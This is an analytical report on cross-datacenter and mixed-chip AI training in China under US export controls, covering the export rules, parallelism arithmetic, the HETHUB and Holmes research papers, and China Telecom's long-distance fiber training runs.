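# Training AI models across datacenters and mixed chips in China under export controls

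## Background: the chip restrictions and what it takes to split a training run

Developers train large AI models on accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of training, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Huawei's Ascend processors. Normally, a fast local network connects thousands of them at one site into a cluster. Since 2022, the United States has restricted the sale of the best accelerators to China. Over roughly the same period, Chinese telecom carriers, laboratories and companies have reported training runs that depart from the normal setup. Some used two or more datacenters at once (cross-datacenter training), some combined chips of different makers or designs (mixed-chip training), and a few did both. If such runs work well, a country could combine many small stocks of different chips into one large cluster, and restrictions on the best chips would constrain it less than intended. Judging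 the reports requires some knowledge of the export rules and more knowledge of the data that chips exchange during training.

### What the US controls restrict

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control office of the US Commerce Department, issued the first rule on 7 October 2022. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required licences for advanced computing chips and for goods bound for Chinese supercomputers. BIS said such computing supported China's military modernization, including weapons of mass destruction, and human rights abuses. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for China whose slower chip-to-chip links kept them under the limits. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the criteria and covered those chips too. The revision took effect on 17 November 2023, according to Covington's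 *U.S. Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023), a law firm summary.

BIS issued the next major rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), in the last days of the Biden administration. It would have set up worldwide licensing tiers and controlled the weights of some advanced models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, and BIS formally withdrew most of it in November 2026.

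Sales to China now fall under a rule of 15 January 2026 (Federal Register, 2026), which moves licence applications for Nvidia's H200, its equivalents and weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. A chip qualifies if its "total processing performance" (TPP) is below 21,000, its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and it was already on sale in the United States. TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. Nvidia's newer Blackwell processors exceed the limit and still face a presumption of denial. Even for the H200, an independent American laboratory must test the chips on US soil, and shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received.

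The H200 is the best Nvidia chip that a company in China may legally buy, but hardly any are arriving. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes the company's interim chief executive as saying that shipments then stopped, but gives no reason. Part of the present shortage comes from China's own policy, because Beijing had by then restricted imports to reduce dependence on American technology. Around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting its approval, while several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each.

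Congress may further limit chip sales to China. The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) lists among the pending bills the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress more power over chip exports, and the Chip Security Act, which would make companies track their processors to prevent smuggling. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that congressional leaders had agreed by 4 December to attach three such bills to the annual defense bill. One of them would bar Blackwell-class sales for at least 18 months but leave the rules for the H200 unchanged.

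Chinese companies can use chips located outside China. Buying chips abroad required a licence, and BIS (2026) confirmed in guidance of 31 May that this requirement covers any firm with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. But BIS had advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing capacity over a network fell outside the export rules. As the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a datacenter in a third country could therefore rent Chinese customers access to chips that nobody could have shipped to them without a licence.

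The rule in force since 19 November 2026 closes much of that gap. BIS (2026) said it was meant to prevent circumvention through datacenters in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a datacenter that provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. That is about 760 H200s, a small cluster by current standards. Datacenters that already supply more have 90 days to obtain a licence. The threshold applies to the combined total across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describe as facilities networked to share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole. An operator therefore cannot stay under it by splitting one Chinese customer's computing across several connected sites.

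### Few chips, of many makes, in many places

周, 孙 and colleagues (2025) describe China's high-end computing capacity as 少、杂、散 (scarce, mixed and scattered) in *AI大模型跨域训练池化调度技术体系白皮书*, a white paper on pooled training from Purple Mountain Laboratories in Nanjing. The capacity is scarce because American restrictions make Nvidia's advanced chips rare, and many competing operators divide up the few that arrive. It is mixed because Chinese chipmakers have pursued several designs at once and keep releasing new models as they try to follow Nvidia. It is scattered because local governments have treated AI computing as public infrastructure, and building projects across the country have each absorbed a share of the chips.

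The laboratory develops software for pooling chips and so benefits if the problem looks large, but other accounts agree with it. *Chinese telcos join rush to build AI models despite chip shortage*, by the German China research institute MERICS, describes a computing center run by the carrier China Mobile with nearly 4,000 accelerators, 33 percent of them domestic, and counts it as one of twelve such centers. The variety of chips has grown since. When SenseTime released a small model in November 2026, more than ten Chinese chipmakers supported it from the first day, including Huawei with its Ascend chips, Biren, Cambricon, Hygon, Kunlunxin, Moore Threads and MetaX. *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands* (Chen, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, reports this as good news. It also cites a Chinese government research academy, which finds that the chips'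 software remains relatively closed and that moving a model between platforms is costly.

Combining this stock raises three difficulties, each of which 周 and colleagues give a Chinese term. The first is different owners (异属), who have planned, built and run their centers independently, so their internal networks and management software may conflict when the centers work on one task. The second is different places (异地), which force traffic to cross a long-distance network with limited bandwidth, variable delay, and packets that are lost or arrive out of order.

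The chips in mixed hardware (异构) differ in more than speed. *H2* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Shanghai AI Laboratory, compares one accelerator that has 96 gigabytes of memory and performs 182 trillion operations per second with another that has 32 gigabytes and performs 512 trillion. Neither is better on both measures, and a division of work that suits the first will not suit the second. Chips from different makers also add numbers in different orders, so the same matrix multiplication gives slightly different results, and engineers have to make sure that these differences do not spoil the training.

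Distance, hardware and ownership can each slow a run badly or stop it, and most of the Chinese reports concern only one or two of them. 周 and colleagues wrote in August 2025 that carriers had worked on distance and that model and chip companies had worked on hardware, but that nobody had yet worked on ownership. They also wrote that the industry had made many announcements and disclosed few details. They say a company training a very large general model will, if it can, use no more than three sites, in the same city and with the same chips. They see pooled capacity as serving businesses that adapt an existing model to their own data, which takes a few dozen chips.

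### Training compute

The usual measure of a run's size is its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that it performs. A good approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. The 6 is roughly the number of operations each parameter requires per token. The forward pass through the model takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, takes about four. Active parameters are the ones used for a given token, which in mixture-of-experts models are only some of the total.

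Training a model with 100 billion parameters, all of them active, on a trillion tokens of text takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹², or 6 × 10²³ FLOP. An H200 running at 40 percent of its peak speed, a plausible figure for a well-run cluster, performs about 400 trillion operations per second. A thousand of them would need 1.5 million seconds, or about 17 days. The 10,000 that several Chinese internet companies have reportedly obtained would need less than two days.

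The total computation in a training run is the product of four quantities: the number of chips, the peak speed of each, the share of that speed they achieve, and the training time. Export controls limit the first two. A developer can make up for some of the loss by training for longer, but one that needs a year to do what a rival does in a month will soon fall far behind. Splitting a run across sites or makes of chip lets a developer use more chips, but it usually lowers the share of peak speed they achieve, by an amount that depends on how the engineers divide the work.

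### Three ways to divide the work

No single accelerator can hold a large model, let alone train it in reasonable time. Developers therefore combine three methods for splitting the work, and each puts a different load on the network.

In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and trains on different data. After every step, the groups must combine their gradients, the proposed changes to each parameter, so that all copies stay identical. In pipeline parallelism, the model's layers are divided into consecutive stages on different chips. The training program splits each batch of data into micro-batches and sends them through the stages in turn, so that the stages can work at the same time. Each stage sends the next one only the results of its last layer, and the corresponding gradients travel back. Tensor parallelism splits single layers across chips, so no chip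 can finish a layer alone. Tang and colleagues count two exchanges among all participating chips in the forward pass of each block of the model. The backward pass normally needs two more.

Suppose the example model has 80 such blocks, each passing on 10,240 numbers per token, and each step covers 1,024 text sequences of 4,096 tokens. A thousand H200s would compute one step in a little over six seconds. Now suppose half the chips are in another city, connected by a 200-gigabit-per-second link, and every number is stored in two bytes.

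| Method used between the two sites | What crosses the link | Amount each way per step | Transfer time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | Gradients for all parameters | 200 gigabytes | 8 seconds |
| Pipeline parallelism | Intermediate results at one boundary, and their gradients | 86 gigabytes | 3.4 seconds |
| Tensor parallelism | Partial results, four times per block | 27,000 gigabytes | 18 minutes |

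Tensor parallelism across cities is impractical even with more bandwidth, because light in optical fiber takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 km and each micro-batch would have to wait out that delay 320 times. 周 and colleagues therefore keep this traffic inside a single server. They say the exchanges between the experts of a mixture-of-experts model have to stay local for the same reason.

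The other two methods can work over long distances, in different ways. Pipeline traffic is smaller and, more importantly, spread over the whole step. While a stage computes one micro-batch, the network can carry the results of the previous one, so with enough micro-batches in progress the delay adds little time except at the beginning and end of the step. 周 and colleagues estimate that tens of gigabits per second are enough for one pipeline, but a large run has several in parallel, and each needs its own share of the link. Pipelines also suit mixed chips, because a slow chip can take fewer layers.

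In data parallelism, groups of chips exchange gradients mostly in a burst towards the end of each step, and the next step cannot start without them. The white paper puts the bandwidth needed at hundreds of gigabits per second for a cluster of a thousand chips, in line with the example. However, the groups do not need to communicate between bursts, which is a major advantage, because combining their results less often would reduce the average load proportionally. Two-stage optimization is based on this idea and has each site take many steps alone before the sites synchronize.

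### Relative efficiency

Reports of split runs usually express success as relative efficiency, which is the throughput of the split or mixed run as a percentage of a baseline's throughput. The baseline might be the same number of chips at one site. A figure of 97 percent means that the run had 3 percent less throughput than its baseline, but does not show how fast the run was in absolute terms.

At 40 percent of peak, a thousand of the slower chips that Tang and colleagues describe (182 trillion operations per second each) would train the example model in 95 days at a single site. Split between two sites at 97 percent relative efficiency, they would take 98 days. Splitting adds only three days, but the run still takes more than five times as long as on H200s. A poorly tuned baseline can also make a run slow despite high relative efficiency. If the single-site run reached only 20 percent of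 peak, the split run would reach about 19 percent.

Slower chips also raise relative efficiency, because a fixed delay is a smaller share of a longer step. If the long-distance link adds a fifth of a second to every step, relative efficiency drops to 97 percent on the H200s, where a step takes about six seconds, but stays above 99 percent on the slower chips, where a step takes about 35 seconds. A high percentage on old or weak accelerators is therefore weak evidence that the same link would be adequate for a cluster of the best ones.

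The choice of baseline matters even more with mixed chips, because there is no obvious run on one type of chip to compare with. Tang and colleagues report a mixed run up to 16.37 percent faster than their baseline of separate runs on one type of chip each. Mixing did not add computing power, but a chip that is short of memory may perform badly alone and better in a mixed run, where another make handles the stages that need the memory. The result is useful to anyone who already owns both kinds, but it is little evidence of how the mixture would compare with an equal number of good chips of one kind. Comparing a run with what the chips denied by export controls could do requires its absolute throughput, or at least the number of chips, parameters, tokens and days.

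### Three claims that reports run together

A model may be described as trained on domestic chips, on mixed chips, or across sites, and none of these claims implies another. "Trained on domestic chips" means that every accelerator in the run was Chinese, though they may all be of one make and in one building. This claim bears on whether Chinese factories can replace imports. "Trained on mixed chips" means that different kinds of accelerators, possibly including Nvidia's, worked on one model in one run, possibly in the same hall. This claim bears on whether leftover chips and small lots can be pooled for training. "Trained across sites" means that parts of a single run executed at the same time in two or more datacenters. This claim concerns only distance, so all the chips could be Nvidia's.

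Job scheduling is different from splitting a training run, though announcements often describe them in similar words. A scheduler sends each whole task to whichever site has free chips. This uses idle capacity, but the capacity of the largest site still limits the size of a run.

Chen cites Zhipu AI as an example of the growing use of domestic chips in training. The company says its GLM-5.3-Flash model "ran entirely" on a cluster of 100,000 Chinese chips during a stealth trial and processed 62 trillion tokens before its release. But a model on trial has normally finished most of its training and is answering requests. Read literally, the statement is about running a model on domestic chips on a very large scale, not training one. The article does not report which chips trained the model, how many makes of chip were used, or how many sites were involved.

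## The first reports, 2023 to 2024: an analyst's claim, Baidu's statement and early systems

A post on X brought wide attention to the idea that Chinese developers were pooling scattered and mixed chips. On 27 September 2024 Patrick Moorhead, chief analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, wrote that China was "the first to train a single GAI model across multiple data centers" (GAI stands for generative AI). He added that China had become very good at running training clusters with more nodes and weaker hardware than American ones. He had heard of the run at an industry meeting that week from "a very large company", in a conversation under a non-disclosure agreement, according to Windows Central's *China is "the first to train a single generative AI model"*.

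News coverage expanded the claim. In his sentence about the run, Moorhead mentioned several datacenters but not different kinds of chips. The headline of Morales's *China makes AI breakthrough, reportedly trains generative AI model* added "and GPU architectures", and Windows Central's headline described a mix of GPUs. Both articles linked the post to separate reports that Chinese researchers were combining GPUs of different brands, such as Nvidia's A100 and Huawei's Ascend 910B. Morales acknowledged that there was no information about the model itself.

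Moorhead did not name the model or its developer, or give the number of sites, the distance between them, the chips used, or the run's length or efficiency. His claim could describe anything from an hour-long test between datacenters on the same street to the full training of a model across distant cities. Nobody appears to have confirmed the story since. China Telecom has reported its own split runs over 120 km and 500 km, so a run of this kind in China is plausible, but no known evidence connects those runs with Moorhead's source.

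### Google's earlier run

Even if the Chinese company did train a model across datacenters, it was probably not the first to do so. In December 2023 Google's Gemini Team reported in *Gemini* (2023) that it had trained Gemini Ultra, then Google's largest model, on the company's own TPUv4 accelerators in multiple datacenters. The chips were grouped into "SuperPods" of 4,096. Google divided the model among the chips inside each SuperPod and used data parallelism between SuperPods. It trained synchronously, combining gradients at every step, rather than synchronizing less often to reduce traffic between SuperPods.

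Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, told the trade publication DCD that the run used "multiple sites, and multiple clusters within those sites", but would not say how many. In DCD's *Training Gemini* he gives two reasons for splitting the run, neither related to a shortage of good chips. The run could survive a power failure or similar trouble at one site, and Google could use a larger cluster than one site had the space and electricity for.

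Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024) had already reported the Gemini Ultra run in *Multi-Datacenter Training* three weeks before Moorhead wrote, along with plans by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to spread training over several campuses. They describe three Google sites around Council Bluffs, Iowa, about 15 miles from each other, and a fourth about 50 miles away. They do not say that Google trained Gemini Ultra there, and Google has not published the distances.

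Google's account also lacks a figure for relative efficiency. The Gemini Team reports a "goodput" of 97 percent, up from 85 percent, but defines goodput as the share of elapsed time spent computing useful new steps. The figure reflects time lost to breakdowns and restarts, so a run could still reach 97 percent if the distance between sites slowed every step.

Google trained Gemini Ultra on one type of chip, in datacenters that may have been close together, so a Chinese developer may still have been the first to split a training run over hundreds of kilometers or between sites with different chips. But Moorhead claimed neither and gave no evidence for them.

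### Baidu's statement

The claim about mixed chips was four months older and had a named source. Baidu (2024), which runs China's largest search engine and a cloud business, published its first-quarter results on 16 May 2024. On the accompanying investor call, its co-founder and chief executive, Robin Li, said that Baidu could now train a large language model on one cluster that combined chips from different makers. According to Baidu's *Earnings Call Transcript* (2024), he said this worked very efficiently on "hundreds, even thousands of GPUs", and called it an important breakthrough because imported GPUs were scarce. When an analyst asked about the chip shortage, he said the method let Baidu use less advanced chips for training.

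Li was speaking about one cluster, not several sites. He did not name the chips or any model trained on them, and he gave no efficiency figure. The scale was also modest compared with the largest training clusters of that year, which Patel and colleagues put at 100,000 GPUs. The Tom's Hardware article *China firms' AI breakthrough can meld GPUs from different brands* noted that Baidu had offered no proof of performance, and that a listed company has an interest in telling investors it can cope with sanctions. On this call, Baidu's chief financial officer told investors that the company's chips would last another year or two, and that it would spend less on equipment in 2024 because high-performance chips were unavailable in China.

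BestHub's *How to Build and Accelerate Multi‑Chip AI Clusters for Large‑Model Training*, a later engineering article on Baidu's AI computing platform, Baige, gives an efficiency of up to 97 percent for mixed training on about a hundred chips and 95 percent on about a thousand. The article calls this figure "model FLOPs utilization" (MFU), which normally means the share of the chips' peak speed that a run achieves, but no large training run comes near 97 percent of peak. The article's worked example shows that the figure is efficiency relative to the combined computing power of the two separate clusters. In the example, a cluster of Nvidia A800s worth 100 units of computing and a cluster of domestic chips worth 80 units together deliver 180 × 0.97, or 174.6 units.

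A companion article, BestHub's *How Baidu’s Baige 4.0 Architecture Redefines AI Compute Efficiency*, says the platform supports more than 18 types of chip and loses at most 5 percent when data passes between different types through the servers' CPUs. This does not mean anyone has trained one model on all of them together.

Baidu's more recent announcements concern clusters with one type of chip. Yicai Global's *Baidu to Launch Next-Gen AI Chip Next Year* reported in November 2025 that Baidu had trained a multimodal model on 5,000 of its own Kunlun P800 chips. According to the news site Coinlive, Baidu said in 2026 that it had trained an important version of ERNIE 5.1, its main language model, on a cluster of only Kunlun chips. Baidu Baige's *Announcing LoongForge* (2026) describes a training framework that has run on several thousand chips on both Nvidia and Kunlun platforms, but it promotes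 the ability to move between the two without keeping separate code, not to combine them in one run. Baidu may well have mixed clusters in its cloud. Still, once it had enough of its own chips, it used uniform clusters for the models it chose to publicize, which suggests that mixing was a stopgap.

### Holmes: one kind of chip, two kinds of network

Two research papers from this period are more informative than either claim because they give set-ups and measurements. *Holmes* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), from the state-backed Zhejiang Lab, deals with training across clusters that have the same GPUs but incompatible network cards. Some clusters use InfiniBand, a dedicated high-speed network, and others use RoCE, which provides similar direct memory access over Ethernet hardware. When a run includes both, standard training software falls back on slow ordinary Ethernet for everything. Holmes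 uses Ethernet only for pipeline traffic between clusters, and keeps data parallelism on each cluster's fast network and tensor parallelism inside each server. In tests on 32 to 64 Nvidia A100s, with models of up to 7.5 billion parameters, it was 11 to 35 percent faster than all-Ethernet training and reached 69 to 90 percent of the speed of an all-InfiniBand cluster. Yang and colleagues suggest the method for clusters in different places, but they only simulated the separate clusters, assumed that connections never failed, and did not train any model to completion.

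### HETHUB: unlike chips in one run

*HETHUB* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) applied much the same division of labor to accelerators of different makes. The team came from the startup Infinigence-AI, the research institute of the carrier China Mobile, Tsinghua University and two other universities, and published the paper in May 2024, the month of Li's statement. The paper begins with the example of a developer that needs 900 Nvidia H100s to train a model with 70 billion parameters, but has only 500, along with 400 Huawei and 700 AMD accelerators. These chips perform 1,000, 320 and 383 trillion operations per second each, respectively, so together they equal 896 H100s, almost exactly enough. This total holds only if the chips lose no performance by working together, and most of the paper is about how to keep that loss small.

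Chips from different makers must exchange data to train a model together, but each maker supplies its own communication library, and these libraries are incompatible. HETHUB offers two solutions. The simpler one copies data from the accelerator to the server's CPU, sends it over Ethernet to the other server, and copies it onto the accelerator there. This makes new kinds of chips easy to add, but the extra copying slows communication. The faster one lets accelerators exchange data directly over InfiniBand, but requires every chipmaker to adapt its software to a common protocol.

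The next problem is to decide which chips do what. The number of possible divisions grows exponentially with the number of layers, and trying them out on hundreds of accelerators would waste days of computing. HETHUB predicts their speed instead, in three steps:

1. It times the model's layers on a few chips of each kind, and records each chip's speed and memory and the bandwidth between the kinds.
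2. A planner generates candidate divisions. Each splits the layers unevenly between the kinds of chip, then spreads the work evenly over servers of the same kind by data parallelism, and evenly over the chips inside a server by tensor parallelism.
3. A simulator estimates the time per training step and the peak memory use of each candidate, and the planner keeps the fastest.

The system uses pipeline parallelism between the two kinds of chip because the link between them is the slowest in the system, and a pipeline sends the least data across it. The paper calculates the size of one transfer as batch size × sequence length × hidden size × 2, where the hidden size is how many numbers each layer passes on per token. For the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, Meta's open model, a single sequence of 4,096 tokens requires a transfer of 4,096 × 8,192 × 2 bytes, or 67 megabytes. The Ethernet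 link in the main test was rated at 25 gigabits per second but achieved 18 to 20, so the transfer would take a little under 30 milliseconds. Eight of the slower chips in that test would need about 110 milliseconds to compute six of the model's 80 layers for the same sequence. The network can therefore send one result while the chips compute the next.

The largest test with detailed throughput figures combined 128 AMD accelerators with 640 of a type that Xu and colleagues call "GPU-accelerator A". (They twice refer to it as "More", so the Chinese company Moore Threads probably made it.) On the 70-billion-parameter model, an AMD chip alone was almost twice as fast as a type A chip. With 12 pipeline stages of 64 chips each, two stages would use AMD chips and ten would use type A. Perfect balance would require 5.75 layers per type A stage, but each stage must have a whole number of layers, so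 a nearly balanced division would give each AMD stage 11 layers and most type A stages 6. Since the slowest stage limits the speed of the whole pipeline, this rounding alone would reduce throughput by about 4 percent.

In the actual test, the mixed cluster achieved 51.11 trillion operations per second per accelerator. In separate clusters, the AMD chips had reached 93.81 trillion and the type A chips 48.08 trillion. The average of these two speeds, weighted by the number of each chip, is 55.7 trillion. Xu and colleagues treat this as the theoretical maximum, and the mixed cluster reached 91.75 percent of it.

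That percentage does not show how much of the AMD chips' capacity was lost. By the same figures, the 640 type A chips alone would deliver about 30,800 trillion operations per second, and all 768 chips together delivered 39,300. Adding the AMD chips raised the total by 28 percent, but this was only about 71 percent of what they could deliver alone. A developer with two models to train would have done better to train one on each group. Pooling is useful when a single run is too big for either group. Even then, the combined speed was low, about what a hundred H200s deliver at 40 percent of their peak.

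The paper's abstract gives a better figure, 97.49 percent, directly after describing the 768-accelerator cluster. It comes from a different mixture. Xu and colleagues also measured utilization, the share of peak speed achieved, for three other pairs of chips on the same model:

| Mixture | Servers | Utilization of each chip alone | Utilization when mixed | Share of theoretical maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
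| Nvidia and type A | 2 | 56.4% and 45.3% | 49.6% | 97.54% |
| AMD and type B | 2 | 38.9% and 28.8% | 31.5% | 93.05% |
| AMD and type C | 120 | 38.9% and 35.3% | 35.0% | 97.49% |

Type C is very probably Huawei's Ascend, since Xu and colleagues say that it uses HCCL, Huawei's communication library. The 120-server result is the most relevant to China's situation and the most impressive in scale, although chip utilization was slightly lower in the mixed cluster than with either kind of chip alone. The theoretical maximum here is also approximate, because it averages the two utilization rates by number of chips, which is exact only if both kinds have the same peak speed.

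Uneven division helped in every test, raising utilization by 9 to 10 percent in the three mixtures in the table and cutting the time per step by 18.69 percent in the 768-accelerator cluster. Some of the utilization gain may come from the number of pipeline stages, which was ten for the even division and twelve for the uneven one.

HETHUB showed that a pipeline can join hundreds of accelerators of different types over an ordinary 25-gigabit link and keep most of their combined speed. Xu and colleagues do not report any distance between the two groups of chips, so the test did not include the delays and lost packets of a long-distance network. They report speeds but no finished model, so the test also did not show whether a model trained this way is as good as one trained on a single type of chip. They list small differences in arithmetic between makes of chip as a third challenge, alongside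 communication and the division of work, but left this problem of accuracy to later systems such as Shanghai AI Laboratory's H2.

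## China Telecom's 120 km and 500 km training runs

China Telecom, one of the country's three large state-owned carriers, tested how distance affects training. It inserted long stretches of its optical network into the middle of a cluster, trained a single large language model across the gap, and measured how much training slowed. It has not claimed to have mixed different makes of chip, as HETHUB did with no distance between them.

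China Telecom has announced two such runs, both on 1,024 GPUs. One trained a 175-billion-parameter model over 120 km of fiber. With either pipeline or data parallelism, it reached more than 95 percent of single-datacenter training speed, according to Developing Telecoms' *China Telecom Completes the Industry's First 1024-GPUs Distributed Lossless AI Computing Cluster*. The other trained a 177-billion-parameter model over 500 km of fiber. Developing Telecoms' *China Telecom Completes Pilot Commercial Deployment of LLM Distributed Training* reports a relative efficiency of 97 to 99 percent for this run, depending on the model and the communication method.

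Distance was probably not the main limit on the 120 km run, since the longer link did at least as well. An earlier result also suggests this. *A congestion control mechanism based on distributed AIDC lossless network* (Ji, Li and Zhu, 2024) described two clusters of 512 GPUs joined over 120 km. Engineers from China Telecom and Huawei submitted it as a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards. In October 2024 their set-up reached only "over 90%" of single-site speed. Better traffic control may explain the improvement since then, but so could an easier test, such as one with more computing between exchanges.

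### Where the chips were, and what they trained

The 500 km is the length of the fiber, not the distance between the chips. China Telecom describes a "500km optical path loopback network" between Wuqing, in Tianjin, and Yinghai, in Beijing, which are only about 70 km apart. In a loopback, engineers join fibers end to end so that the light covers the same route several times. Half the chips may have been in each place, with the signals making several passes between them, or all the chips may have been in one building, with the light going to the other city and back. The company writes of computing centers "across regions", which suggests two sites but does not confirm it. The 120 km run also used "multiple loopbacks", between the Wuqing and Runze datacenters, which are therefore probably well under 120 km apart.

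Looping the fiber makes little difference to the training software, because light takes as long to travel through 500 km of looped fiber as through 500 km of straight fiber. But a loop does not test the operation of two distant centers, each with its own power supply and staff, connected by a cable that construction crews could cut anywhere along hundreds of kilometers.

China Telecom describes the chips only as "GPUs", and its network figures are a weak clue to which ones it used. The stated bandwidth on the computing side is 102.4 terabits per second, exactly 200 gigabits per second for each of 512 chips. That speed is common in servers with either Huawei's Ascend 910B or Nvidia's A800. Huawei's engineers helped design the network, but they could have done so whoever made the chips. Since these details don't identify the chips, the runs are evidence only about training over distance.

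Neither announcement gives a duration, a number of training tokens or any measure of the model's quality. The 175-billion-parameter model has the same design as GPT-3, which engineers often use as a standard workload. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens in 2020. Training on that many tokens takes 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP. At 40 percent of its peak speed, a chip in the A800's class performs about 125 trillion operations per second, so 1,024 of them would need about four weeks. Comparing speeds takes only enough training steps for a stable average, perhaps an hour's worth. China Telecom compared several models and communication methods, which suggests a series of short measurements. It calls the 500 km run a "pilot commercial deployment" but names no customer, and it does not connect either run with its own TeleChat models, which it trained on Huawei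 chips.

### Fitting a cluster's traffic into a narrow link

The link in the 500 km run carried 3.2 terabits per second, one thirty-second of the bandwidth on the computing side. Engineers call this a convergence ratio of 32:1. Li, Ji and Zhu (2024), in *Framework of Distributed AIDC Network*, a companion proposal to the IETF, describe the route that data takes from one site to another:

1. Each server sends its data to a "leaf" switch, which passes it on at full bandwidth.
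2. The leaf switches connect to "spine" switches, which join all the servers at the site. The bandwidth may already narrow here.
3. Gateways at the edge of the cluster receive the traffic for other sites, and the bandwidth may narrow again.
4. Optical equipment puts this traffic onto several wavelengths of light, which share a fiber to the other site.

A central controller collects information about the traffic and how the developers have divided the model, and plans paths for the whole network. Each wavelength in China Telecom's runs carried 800 gigabits per second. Full bandwidth between the sites would have required 128 wavelengths, but a ratio of 32:1 requires only four.

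So narrow a link can be enough because tensor-parallel traffic, by far the largest share, stays inside the servers. With data parallelism between the sites and 16 bits per gradient, the 177-billion-parameter model sends this much in each direction per step:

177 × 10⁹ × 16 bits = 2.83 × 10¹² bits

2.83 × 10¹² bits ÷ 3.2 × 10¹² bits per second = 0.89 seconds

For a large, infrequent exchange such as this one, bandwidth matters far more than distance. Light travels 500 km through fiber in 2.5 milliseconds, but transmitting the data takes about 350 times as long. Even at the full 102.4 terabits per second, transmission would take 28 milliseconds, or 11 times as long as the light's trip.

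How much the exchange slows training depends on how long each training step takes. With 1,024 sequences of 4,096 tokens per step and A800-class chips, as in the earlier example, computing one step takes 35 seconds. If the chips sit idle during the exchange, relative efficiency is 35 ÷ 35.9, or a little over 97 percent, which is at the bottom of China Telecom's range. Starting to send gradients before the backward pass has finished would raise it. The reported figures are therefore believable without any exotic technique, provided the network delivers its rated bandwidth.

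Pipeline parallelism needs even less bandwidth. GPT-3's design passes 12,288 numbers per token from layer to layer, or about 100 gigabytes in each direction per step. Spread over 35 seconds, this is 24 gigabits per second, less than 1 percent of the link's capacity.

By the same arithmetic, relative efficiency would be lower on faster or larger clusters. On 1,024 H200s, the step would take 11 seconds and relative efficiency would fall to about 92 percent. With ten times as many A800-class chips and the same batch, the step would take 3.5 seconds and relative efficiency would be about 80 percent. Developers usually enlarge the batch as their clusters grow, which helps, but beyond some size a larger batch adds little to what the model learns per step, and they need more bandwidth instead. Ten times the bandwidth would take 40 wavelengths, which is expensive but within the capacity of a modern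 fiber pair. China Telecom's high percentages come from a cluster that is small by current standards, since 1,024 A800-class chips equal only about 320 H200s.

Another option is to send fewer bits. *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) simulated training in which each site takes many steps alone before sending an update. On a very small model, 5 bits per value did almost as well as 16 and tripled the rate at which a 1,000 km link could carry updates. If the same compression worked for gradients exchanged at every step, the 0.89 seconds would fall to 0.28. Reddy notes that nobody has yet measured how much precision a language model needs late in training.

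Some American operators have instead bought links with far more capacity. StorageReview's *WhiteFiber's Project Redwood Links Two H200 Clusters* describes two sites 52 miles (84 km) apart with 111.2 terabits per second between them, about 35 times the capacity of China Telecom's link. China Telecom is still upgrading its backbone. According to 钛媒体's *中国电信董事长柯瑞文：将适度超前建设算力基础设施* (2026), its chairman said in July 2026 that it would upgrade its transmission links to 800 gigabits faster. The company cannot yet assume that every pair of its computing centers has a link like the one in the test.

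### Keeping packets from getting lost

The calculation above assumed that every packet arrives. Training clusters move data by remote direct memory access (RDMA), which copies it from one machine's memory to another's without occupying their CPUs. RDMA is fast but handles packet loss poorly, because many network cards respond to one missing packet by resending that packet and every one after it. Li and colleagues warn that even a few lost packets sharply reduce performance.

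Inside a datacenter, switches avoid packet loss by signaling senders to slow down before a queue overflows. In the most common method, a congested switch marks the packets passing through it, and the receiver detects the marks and sends a warning back to the sender. Over a few hundred meters this takes microseconds. Over 500 km the round trip takes 5 milliseconds, and at 3.2 terabits per second another 2 gigabytes enter the link in that time. An ordinary datacenter switch has a buffer of around a tenth of a gigabyte, so it would overflow long before the sender slowed down.

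Ji and colleagues shorten the loop by having the congested device send a message directly to the network device nearest the sender, which calculates how far each flow must slow down and instructs the server. This saves only part of the delay, since the message must still cross the long link. The larger gain comes from the fact that training runs the same flows at the same point of every step. The device nearest the sender records which flows caused congestion in the first step and slows them in later steps without waiting for a message. They expect losses only in the first step.

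In the 120 km tests, the failure of one 800-gigabit wavelength could also cut computing efficiency by more than 40 percent. Lost capacity alone would hardly explain such a large drop. On a link of four wavelengths, losing one would lengthen the gradient exchange in the example from 0.89 to 1.18 seconds, an increase of less than 1 percent of the step time. More likely, flows from the failed wavelength lost packets or crowded onto the remaining ones. Training is synchronous, so all 1,024 chips wait for the slowest flow.

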